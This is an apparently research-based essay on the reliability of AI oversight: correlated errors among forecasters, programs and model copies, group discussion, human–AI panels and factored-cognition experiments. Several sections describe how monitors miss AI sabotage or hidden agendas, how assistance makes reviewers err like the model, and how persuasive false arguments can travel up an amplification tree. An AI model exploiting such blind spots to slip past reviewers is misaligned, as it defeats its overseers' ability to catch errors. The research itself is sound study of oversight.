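Picking better judges reduces shared errors less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, halving each forecaster's error rate would make it eight times rarer for three forecasters to all be wrong. In these data, the rate at which all three were wrong fell roughly in proportion to a single forecaster's error rate, so halving one would about halve the other. Three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, about 20 times the 0.15% expected with independent errors. The best forecasters apparently made fewer avoidable mistakes,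 so a larger share of their remaining errors came from surprises that their peers also failed to predict.

### When shared mistakes do less harm

Correlated errors hurt when judges back each other up, but they help when every judge has to be right. Beaumaster and Schrater illustrate this with two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time, and the same error rate can be applied to the two contract readers. If the second reader is there only to catch what the first misses, the company overlooks a clause when both readers miss it. That happens 4% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% of the time if they always miss the same clauses, in which case the second reader adds nothing.

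Suppose instead that one reader checks the price and the other checks the notice period, and the company needs both to be right. If each reader is wrong on 20% of contracts and their errors are independent, at least one of them is wrong on 36% of contracts. If their errors always fall on the same contracts, perhaps because some contracts are badly drafted throughout, that figure drops to 20%, since the same number of mistakes is spread over fewer contracts.

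The forecasters show both effects. When three people came from the most accurate third, all three were right on 64.5% of questions, compared with the 55.5% expected if their mistakes were independent. A manager who looked only at individual accuracy could therefore approve a team that fails a requirement or reject one that meets it. If three people serve as backups for one another and may all be wrong on at most 1% of questions, the manager would wrongly approve a team from the most accurate tenth. If all three must be right on at least 60% of questions, the manager would wrongly reject a team from the most accurate third.

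Most real systems mix the two arrangements, so the net effect is hard to guess. Beaumaster and Schrater had predicted that shared errors would help in one version of the card game Hanabi, in which a single misreading can end the game. The benefit appeared, but the loss of backup cancelled it. An amplified judgement also mixes the two, because panels vote at each step and every step in the chain must be right. Independence is most valuable within each panel. Between steps, mistakes do less damage when they cluster in the same chain than when they are spread over many chains.

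### Programs that fail together

Software engineers ran into the problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer uses the output that most of the versions agree on. The method depends on separate teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

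Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar reflections came from a missile, all from the same specification. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

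Many of the shared faults came from gaps in understanding that a careful programmer could easily have. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check the angle they form at one of the points. The points lie on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds. Experience did not prevent shared faults, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several. Studying at the same university did not explain the pattern either, because in a first analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

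About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that compilers and tests tend to catch unusual slips and leave behind typical human misconceptions. If so, ordinary quality control makes errors rarer but makes the remaining ones more correlated. The same selection effect leaves subtle errors in a model's output after reviewers have rejected the obvious ones.

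The experiment covered one small program, of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting between programs may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The question has become practical again because AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this.

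Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for ways all the copies could fail together and change the design accordingly, rather than relying on chance for diversity. For human judges, the obvious things to change are what they can say to one another and who, or what, is on the panel.

### Letting judges argue

A vote gives a careless answer the same weight as a well-founded one. Discussion lets the person with better reasons explain them, so a group could in principle reach the right answer even when most of its members start out wrong.

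Many people make the same mistake on the Wason selection task, a standard test of reasoning. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. People working alone succeed 10% to 20% of the time. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, small groups that discussed the task succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. Trouche, Sander and Mercier set out to explain this result in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). Later experiments have found smaller but still large gains.

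Trouche and colleagues used other puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, Paul is looking at Linda and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say that nobody can tell, since they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

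Of 87 Swiss students, 22% solved this puzzle alone, and 63% had the right answer after discussing it in groups of three to five. Voting would have made things worse, because if each of three people is independently right 22% of the time, their majority is right about 12% of the time. But all 11 groups in which at least one member had the solution adopted it, including five in which a single student faced others who all agreed on the wrong answer. Three more groups worked out the answer although no member had started with it. The researchers left out one group that had understood the puzzle but objected that a widower might be neither married nor unmarried.

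Discussion in effect turned these groups from a majority vote into a parallel system, in which the group succeeds if any one member finds the solution. If four people each have an independent 22% chance of seeing the solution, all four will miss it only 37% of the time.

Trouche and colleagues checked whether the students with the right answer persuaded others simply by sounding more confident. In four of the 11 groups, the person who was right was not the most confident member. In a separate online experiment, people saw one written argument against their own answer, with no sign of how confident its writer was. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% changed their minds, while none of the 19 who were right did. The researchers also altered the puzzle so that "cannot be determined" became correct, and showed people the same argument for "yes", which was now invalid. It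 persuaded one person in 26. People who could not find the solution alone could evidently tell a good argument for it from a bad one.

Seeing other people's answers without their reasons helps much less than hearing the reasons too. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* found that a correct but counter-intuitive answer spread through large groups when members could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. People also seem to undervalue argument. Across six studies, *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* found that most people, including specialists, expected discussion of the Wason task to help less than it does.

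#### When discussion spreads mistakes

These puzzles suit discussion unusually well because each has a short proof that most listeners can follow once they hear it. The outcome can be worse even on mathematical problems. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs in which the more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did seven of the 12 pairs in which the more confident partner was wrong. Work by Aramovich and Larson in 2013 suggests one reason is that a person who alone has the right answer may never mention it if they are unsure of it.

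On matters of judgement, people may be unable to prove their answers, and their confidence then has more influence on what the group decides. For questions about perception and general knowledge, adding up members' opinions, weighted by each member's confidence, can largely reproduce the result of a group's discussion. Such discussion doesn't help when most members confidently make the same mistake.

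The forecasting data in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* contain some evidence that errors spread between teammates. Some forecasters worked in teams and could see their teammates' forecasts. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and the accuracy of the people, two teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two forecasters from different teams, and the figure for three teammates was 1.21. Forecasters who had only received the same training showed no such excess. Team membership may not have been random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, it is fairly small compared with the overall tendency of forecasters to be wrong together, which was 2.7 times as high as it would be if their errors were independent. Most of that larger excess presumably comes from the questions themselves.

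Whether an AI system's plan is safe lies somewhere between the two kinds of question. Sometimes a reviewer can point to the line that deletes the backups, and the others will see the problem at once. At other times the reviewers disagree about how likely something is, and there is no line to point to. A sensible precaution is to record each reviewer's answer before anyone speaks, as Zhuge and colleagues did with their three experts. The record will then show any initial disagreement, even if the final verdict is unanimous.

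### Copies of one model

An organisation could also look for judges whose errors are independent by adding AI models to its panel. They are cheap enough to use by the hundred, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Beaumaster and Schrater had language models read a record of the opening rounds of a Hanabi game, in which players give one another hints, and infer which of two hinting conventions each player followed. Where the record contained evidence about a player, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The chance that three copies of the same model were all wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%.

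When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread such a player, three other copies all did the same 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the weaker model. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are all wrong as often as 1.6 independent judges of the same accuracy would be. For Opus 5.5, the equivalent number of judges is 1.1. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for 13 times as long made no real difference to its accuracy or this number.

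This seems to conflict with the million-move puzzle, in which voting among copies of one small model removed every error. The difference is probably in the kind of error each task produces. When a copy has the right strategy, a wrong move is usually a random slip that other copies don't repeat, so voting removes it. But whatever leads one copy to misinterpret ambiguous evidence tends to lead the others to the same misinterpretation.

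Mixing different models reduces shared mistakes somewhat. Three judges drawn from four different Claude models were all wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed judges were less accurate individually. But different models still share mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* notes that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found in 2025 that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more with more accurate models.

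### People and AI on one panel

A person may be a better partner for an AI judge than another AI would be. Researchers use the term "human–AI complementarity" for cases where a person and an AI together perform better than either alone, which requires them to make mistakes on different questions.

People and models make some of the same mistakes. On the safety questions that Shi and colleagues assembled, Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, slightly more often than the human raters' vote at 62.5%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. On questions held back for testing, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, and between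 Sonnet and Google's Gemini it was 0.60. By the formula for the effective number of independent judges, a human committee and a model together count as 1.4, and the two models count as 1.25.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes how people's mistakes differ from a model's. In conversations where an AI might be pursuing a hidden agenda, people were good at noticing social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. In records of agents that might be sabotaging their task, people spotted the kinds of signs that would suggest everyday fraud, and the model found sabotage hidden in routine operations.

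#### Knowing whom to believe

An overseer can benefit from these differences only by knowing whose answer to take on each question. The usual method is to take the AI's answer when it is confident and a person's when it is not. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that this method was better at checking facts than either people or AI alone.

The gain has not carried over well to other tasks. Xu and colleagues tried the method on questions about facts, specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of them and a majority of human raters on 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish that improvement from chance. There was little to gain, because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify them. On the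 deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The raters were members of the public, and experts might have added more.

Shi and colleagues had a better chance of gaining from combining the two, since their raters were nearly as accurate as the model. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination afterwards, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using either the raters or the model alone, whichever was better. So people and models on one panel make partly different mistakes, but nobody has a dependable way to tell which of them is wrong in a given case.

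#### Help that makes people err like the model

The alternative is to show people the AI's work and let them decide. This usually makes their answers more like the model's, including where the model is wrong.

Xu and colleagues showed raters the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where the model was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

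In the later study by Shi and colleagues, raters who saw Sonnet's answers corrected fewer of its errors than unaided raters did. Unaided raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence, were right on 20.6%. Often the correct answer was on the list and raters passed over it. In one set of questions about lying, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because raters with assistance also made fewer mistakes where Sonnet was right. The total therefore does not show that the panel had lost much of its independence. The comparison is between groups of raters and does not prove that the assistance caused the change, though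 a second form of assistance, with Gemini, was accompanied by a similar drop.

What people are shown appears to affect how well they judge when to trust an AI. In the fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues found that people relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They judged better when they saw only the search results and evidence it had gathered. Shi and colleagues recommend building on that finding and asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. They tested neither idea, and they want future experiments to concentrate on questions where the model is confidently wrong, because a confidence rule would never send those to a person. Both suggestions are easy for the company with the supply contract to follow. The model can mark the clauses that mention money and show its opinion only after the readers have written down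 theirs.

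## Splitting a hard question into easier ones

When most people get a question wrong, a larger panel does not help, and discussion helps only if somebody can show the others why the right answer is right. Amplification replaces the hard question with easier ones, which people get wrong less often. To find out whether the supplier can raise prices, the company asks many small questions that an ordinary reader nearly always gets right, instead of asking one reader the whole question. The remaining errors should be mostly random, and voting can remove random errors.

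Splitting a question works only if the pieces are much easier than the whole. Suppose a single reader gets the whole question wrong 40% of the time, and the company replaces it with 20 sub-questions that all need correct answers. If readers err independently on 1% of the sub-questions, at least one answer is wrong only 18% of the time. If they err on 5%, that figure is 64%, though taking the majority answer of three readers on each sub-question would bring it down to 14%. But if just one of the 20 sub-questions misleads 70% of readers, the conclusion fails at least 70% of the time, and majority voting raises the failure rate. The split therefore has to remove every misleading question.

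*Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research non-profit that ran the best-known early experiments on the subject, describes a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer, which is enough to look up facts and do a calculation but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. They can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy has 100 helpers too, the group puts in about 2,500 hours, more than a working year, and one more level brings the total to 250,000 hours. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that such a group can solve hard problems even though nobody in it spends more than 15 minutes on anything.

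### When a sub-question counts as simpler

Christiano's case for splitting comes from security amplification, his companion procedure to reliability amplification. He was worried about attacks, meaning messages that make a cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. If a group splits up such a message, perhaps nobody sees enough of the argument to be persuaded. Much of this reasoning also applies to questions on which nearly everyone makes the same honest mistake.

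The argument needs a measure of how simple a question is. Christiano imagines that somebody asks him to make up a question at random, by any method that isn't malicious. He writes µ(Q) for the probability that question Q comes out, and defines its complexity as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

Rarer questions count as more complex. With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million has about 20.

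Half of the time, Christiano supposes, he uses one particular method. He makes up a random question and then picks one of the sub-questions that would arise in answering it. This makes sub-questions common, because the same one can arise from many parents. "When did the First World War end?" helps with "Did the war cause the Great Depression?" and also with "Did the war spread the Spanish flu?" If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to the sub-question Q′, and each leads to N sub-questions, then

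µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Suppose 200 parents lead to the same sub-question, each parent has a probability of one in a billion, and N is 16. The sub-question then has a probability of at least 200/32 (about six) in a billion, which makes it at least six times as common as any of its parents and at least 2.6 bits simpler. With only ten parents, the formula doesn't guarantee that the sub-question is simpler. In general, a sub-question is certain to be simpler than its parent if that parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the parents' combined probability. When N is 16, this means that somebody who saw only the sub-question would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which parent it came from.

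That condition has a drawback, because a sub-question must leave out context that would reveal where it came from. "Is a surcharge part of a price?" could come from thousands of contracts. "Does clause 97 allow a surcharge, given the definition in clause 4?" could come from very few, so the formula gives little reason to call it simpler than the question about the whole contract, even though this sub-question may be exactly what the company needs answered.

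If every question above some basic level of complexity can be broken into simpler ones, and the simplest attack on one person is above that level, then a group can break any dangerous message into harmless pieces. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on any member. Building groups out of such groups makes the simplest attack more complex again, and Christiano hopes that repeating this will eventually leave no attack simple enough for anybody to find.

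Part of this can be tested directly, because people can search the simple questions for attacks. A person who writes one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces roughly 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano guessed that people looking for attacks deliberately would find them ten to a thousand times as often as by chance, so it seemed feasible to check the equivalent of 100 million random questions. The searchers would almost certainly see an attack that comes up once in ten million random questions, but would have only about a 1% chance of seeing one that comes up once in ten billion. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack and unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he did not know where between those numbers the assumption would become unsafe.

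Christiano was sure his definition of complexity was not right and expected someone to find a better one. Honest mistakes pose a further difficulty. A tester can probably see when a colleague has stopped cooperating, but will not notice a wrong answer if they share the misconception behind it. Searching for mistakes therefore requires an answer key, even when the questions are simple.

### Knowledge that does not survive splitting

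Some abilities work only on a whole problem. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave the example of translation. A fluent translator has absorbed patterns from a huge number of sentences and can use them only by reading a sentence and letting the translation come to mind. If the sentence is split among people who each see only a fragment, none of them can use that skill.

Christiano accepted this and proposed to split tasks anyway. Translation quality would fall with each round of splitting, until the system had no knowledge of French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer, a person who can respond only to a limited set of questions, such as the billion most common.

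It is an open question whether the remaining abilities are enough. A system that has lost its French could relearn it from grammar books or human translators and store what it learned in a form that no single member has to take in. Christiano thought this could be good enough if the system became skilled at using outside information. On that view, the basic questions need to contain only a core of reasoning from which large groups can rebuild everything else. Assuming amplification works at all, he thought this core was equally likely to be one that researchers understand or a messy one copied from people.

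Dai was more pessimistic, because understanding what a question means may be the same kind of knowledge as fluency in French. Someone with a shallow understanding of ordinary language often doesn't notice that a sentence has two meanings. An overseer who handles only small pieces would then take requests too literally without realising it. This seems worse for reliability than losing French, because a system may detect that it can't translate, but if it overlooks an ambiguity it will confidently answer the wrong question.

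### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought ran an early trial between September and November 2018. Volunteers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that take both insight and a computer program to solve. Each player had ten minutes with a shared page of notes and a shared program, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

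The 103 volunteers began 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. The typical chain therefore took about as long as a single programmer would have needed, but it didn't solve its problem. Some chains came close, and on one problem, 13 attempts ended with an answer that was off by a hundred-millionth.

The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours. They made good progress, but one line of their program wrongly recorded the first digit of a number as unused, and the mistake was still there when the last player stopped. Ought thinks this mistake probably explains the failure. Like Panko's code inspectors, the players had to find errors in code, and each had only ten minutes. That was long enough to write the faulty line but not to understand a long program well enough to find its mistakes.

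One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no obvious next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read it. The work went best when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the rest. Some players spent their turns tidying the notes for those who came after, and players developed a system of labels to mark what readers could skip.

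The trial is weak evidence against factored cognition. Most volunteers played only a few times and had little chance to develop a method, and Ought did not run a proper comparison with people working alone. A relay is also a poor model of a tree, in which separate people answer separate sub-questions. The trial does show that when people divide work, they must also explain it to the next person, which can take up most of a short turn.

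### Judging an argument one step at a time

In January 2020 Ought published a test that was closer to the theory. An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step of the argument. The judges had not read the review. Each saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence shown.

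The researchers combined these estimates using a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its case passes. They tested each claim at three depths. At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, they saw a case with sub-claims between the claim and the quotations, averaging 4.2 steps. The analysis covers 2,722 judgements and 49 of these claim trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones.

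| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that are true) | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 55% | 65% | 69% |

The counts at depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, the number of trees Ought built before setting aside two with too few judgements.

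These are the best results the data allow. Several people judged each step, so the researchers had to choose which estimate to use (the lowest, the middle one or something in between) and how high it had to be for the step to pass. They chose both settings after seeing the results, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. At two other settings that look just as reasonable, accuracy at depth 2 was 59% and 55%, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Random guessing would get 34 or more of 49 claims right less than 1% of the time, but that calculation doesn't account for choosing the settings afterwards.

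In the best-performing setting at depth 2, a step passed only if practically the lowest of its seven or eight estimates was above 23%. A claim received about 32 judgements across all its steps, and a single very sceptical one could get it rejected, so the rule rejected more than half of the true claims. The researchers needed such a strict rule because judges were too trusting. The average estimate was above 50% for most claims, even false ones, so a rule based on the average would have let more false claims through.

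The figures also show less about splitting than they seem to. Judges at depth 0 had no evidence, so the improvement from depth 0 to depth 1 shows only that evidence helps. Splitting starts at depth 2, where the gain over depth 1 is a couple of claims, and some depth 2 judges also saw more text. Ought says its results do not establish a difference between depths 1 and 2. Its employees wrote the claims and picked ones that suited a case with sub-claims.

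#### Why false claims got through

The researchers examined the nine false claims that passed under a more lenient setting. In eight cases, judges failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Eight cases also involved steps that were too complicated. Less often, the language was ambiguous or figurative, the claim was arguably true, or the second expert had chosen poor quotations.

One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the whole world despite China's ban. The sub-claims were that the review stressed the film's politics, that it described a politically charged reception, and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread despite the ban. Together they sound convincing, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations,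 and no quotation can show that something is absent from the review. Hidden flaws of this kind are also a problem in debates between AI systems.

Another claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations calling the characters "rich kids" and "brats". Anyone who had read the whole review would know that the characters were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. But the evidence for this was spread across perhaps 5,000 characters of text, and a rebuttal could quote only 200. This is the same problem as with clauses 4 and 97, even though the review takes only a few minutes to read.

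The lenient setting also rejected 12 true claims. In eight of those cases, the experts' mistakes in writing the claim or building the case contributed substantially. Under a weakest-link rule, one bad step is enough to reject a true claim. Ought proposed letting the second expert argue in words, checking the experts' work, and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had not yet tried any of these.

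### Errors that build up from level to level

The research group EleutherAI tested how GPT-3, a 2020 language model that was poor at arithmetic, performed as trees got deeper. In one task, the model had to evaluate expressions with nested brackets, either in one go or one operation at a time. In a branching task, it had to evaluate a function defined by two values of another function, which could in turn depend on two values of a third.

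| Levels | Brackets, one go | Brackets, step by step | Branching, one go | Branching, split up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% right | 66% right | 2.8% right | 22% right |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17% | 0% | 0.9% |

Splitting improved accuracy at every level, from about four times at one level to eleven times at three. But the results became less usable as the expressions got harder, because every step had to be right. On harder mathematical word problems, where the worked examples left many steps unstated, the model did no better than guessing, with or without splitting. Leading models can now do such arithmetic, so the percentages are out of date, but splitting can still improve accuracy by a wide margin and leave most answers wrong.

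An ambitious early test used whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to a summary of the book. A typical book had about 200 passages and three further levels of summaries. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two, and they needed to read only the text the model was summarising at that step. Reading a whole book took them over 12 hours, so judging complete summaries would have cost more than 50 times as much for each example.

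For the final test, people read 40 popular new books in full and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, a score that human summaries also received, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than human ones. The ratings for whole books were well below the ratings for any single step. Each step produced a fair summary of its input, but the input already contained mistakes from the levels below, and nobody was checking the steps against the book.

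Some of the mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Other information was lost because it was spread too thinly. If a novel builds up a resentment through dozens of small remarks, each remark may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme disappears even though every summary is reasonable. Voting would not help here, because any sensible reader of the passage would leave the remark out.

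The people doing the training also became less reliable at higher levels, agreeing with one another less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Wu and colleagues suggest treating lower summaries as an aid and letting judges go back to the original text whenever something looks contradictory or confusing, though they could not try this with the models of the time. Doing so would catch some errors before they moved up a level, but it would mean giving up the strict rule that nobody sees much of the whole text.

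### Letting a model do the splitting

In all these experiments, as in the million-move puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved, people either split the problem themselves or supplied a recipe or worked examples for splitting it. In 2026 Xu and colleagues instead had GPT-5-mini decide how to divide each question. The model produced nearly nine sub-tasks per question, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. Human raters answered the sub-tasks where its confidence was below 80%, about one in five. The model then combined everything into a final answer. The researchers tried this only on questions where the model had been least sure of its original answer.

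Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of unaided raters on questions about long stories, 18 points higher on very hard academic questions and 10 points higher on factual questions that need a web search. It was 42 points lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and unchanged on all three sets about deception. The samples were very small. The hard academic questions and GPQA Diamond contributed at most about 15 questions each, so a single question moves the result by seven points or more. On the long stories, people handled only 0.5% of the sub-tasks, so the gain came almost entirely from the model.

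The failure on deception is the most instructive result because the researchers could see its cause. When a conversation was about gardening, the model divided it into questions about gardening. None of these questions was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so answering them all perfectly would not have helped. Xu and colleagues recommend instructions for splitting that preserve the original purpose. That may work for a known purpose such as spotting deception, but someone still has to know the purpose and notice when the sub-tasks no longer serve it.

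Bowkis and colleagues doubt that research on AI safety will break down into easy pieces. For example, deciding whether a new system is safe might involve judging how much we can learn about it from an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model. Experts can disagree about that as much as about the original question. Splitting is still useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how far this holds.

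Combining the answers is also a problem. Suppose each of ten papers, taken alone, doubles the odds that a system is safe. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024 if they are independent, but if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may raise the odds little more than one paper would. People judging the papers separately can't see whether the papers share an assumption, so whoever combines their answers has to work it out. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't help that person satisfactorily.

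### Is the splitting itself the hard part?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has made the broadest case against factored cognition. He describes his main essay on the subject as a deliberately one-sided rant, but its argument is serious. He thinks there are few ways to divide a problem cleanly, so that each part can be solved with little knowledge of the others, and that people are bad at finding them. Companies would pay a fortune for a reliable way to do this, he argues, yet large organisations are still full of work that doesn't fit within any one department. He adds that, in his experience, product designers who can write code do far better than a designer and a programmer working together.

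Another researcher supported him, drawing on experience in hardware design. Ten people can build something none of them could alone, but only by constantly explaining things to one another until they all understand much of the project. Sometimes the best fix for a problem with a laser is a change to the software, which a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would never discover.

Dai replied that economists mostly explain the inefficiency of organisations by conflicts of interest, which copies of one helpful person would not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who wanted the same thing, and that they still had many coordination problems. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a company has to teach its way of working to every employee, whereas a system built from one AI model has to learn it only once, so it could use far more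 elaborate procedures. Wentworth accepted that this was a real advantage, but said that if the whole plan depends on it, somebody should be testing such procedures on people now.

The relay trial does little to settle the argument between Wentworth and Shah, because both expected its result. Wentworth treats it as confirming what any office worker could have predicted. Before anybody had played, Shah guessed that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long in relay as it would take him alone, but he remained hopeful about factored cognition with longer turns and practised teams. The gardening conversations support Wentworth better, because in them a capable model had ample opportunity to split the question well and still left out the point of the question.

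#### A mistake at the top

His second objection is that the person who asks the first question may ask the wrong one. Suppose the company's manager asks whether the supplier can raise the price, but needs to know whether the total cost can go up. Every reader below may answer correctly, and the company still gets an unexpected delivery charge. Nobody in the tree can correct the manager, because the real question exists only in the manager's head. Delegation does not remove this weakness, because a manager who can't tell an expert from an impressive fraud can't reliably choose somebody else to tell them apart.

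One reply is that the manager should keep the question whole. They could give it to several teams, have each take a different approach, and have other teams criticise the results. Anyone lower down could look up the original request and ask what it meant. HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could spend more than 99% of its effort on such checks. HCH's defender in this exchange admitted that the reply is weaker for iterated amplification, where a real system has to spend resources on every check.

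Wentworth was unconvinced, because the person at the top still has to think of all this. He complained that each time somebody finds a flaw in the scheme, the reply is that the people in it will deal with it, and the list of things they must remember gets longer without anybody writing it down. Watching the system doesn't reveal what is missing from the list, because an answer that overlooks something looks much like a complete one unless the observer already knows the truth.

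He concedes that the same is true of a person thinking alone, so the objection doesn't show that the amplified answer is worse than the manager's own. But the manager's blind spots can still limit the whole system, however many people are in it, and every further split is another chance to leave something out.

A larger tree may also let more persuasive but false arguments reach the top. Wentworth imagines somebody far down the tree who ignores their task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some striking argument. If it is persuasive enough, each level passes it on. A very large tree will produce many such arguments, and the most persuasive will tend to reach the top whether or not they are true, even if everybody means well. Approval-based training selects for convincing mistakes in the same way. Regular checks against experiments should weaken this selection, and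 Wentworth agreed that he would be much more optimistic about a group that could run them.

### Can people with a day each invent calculus?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that small contributions can add up to deep understanding. He set out his view in 2018 in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. Much of the exchange is about whether the system would keep its members' good intentions, but part of it is about competence.

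Yudkowsky imagines people who live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and are bright enough to learn some algebra by evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. He chose this method because no everyday comparison conveys it well enough for somebody to use it, whereas acceleration gives a layperson some idea of a second derivative. As far as he can see, the group could succeed only by carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understands.

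He calls such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language. The comparison is troubling for the reliability of judgement because people who follow a procedure they don't understand can check that they followed it, but they can't tell whether the result makes sense, which is the judgement they were put in the system to provide.

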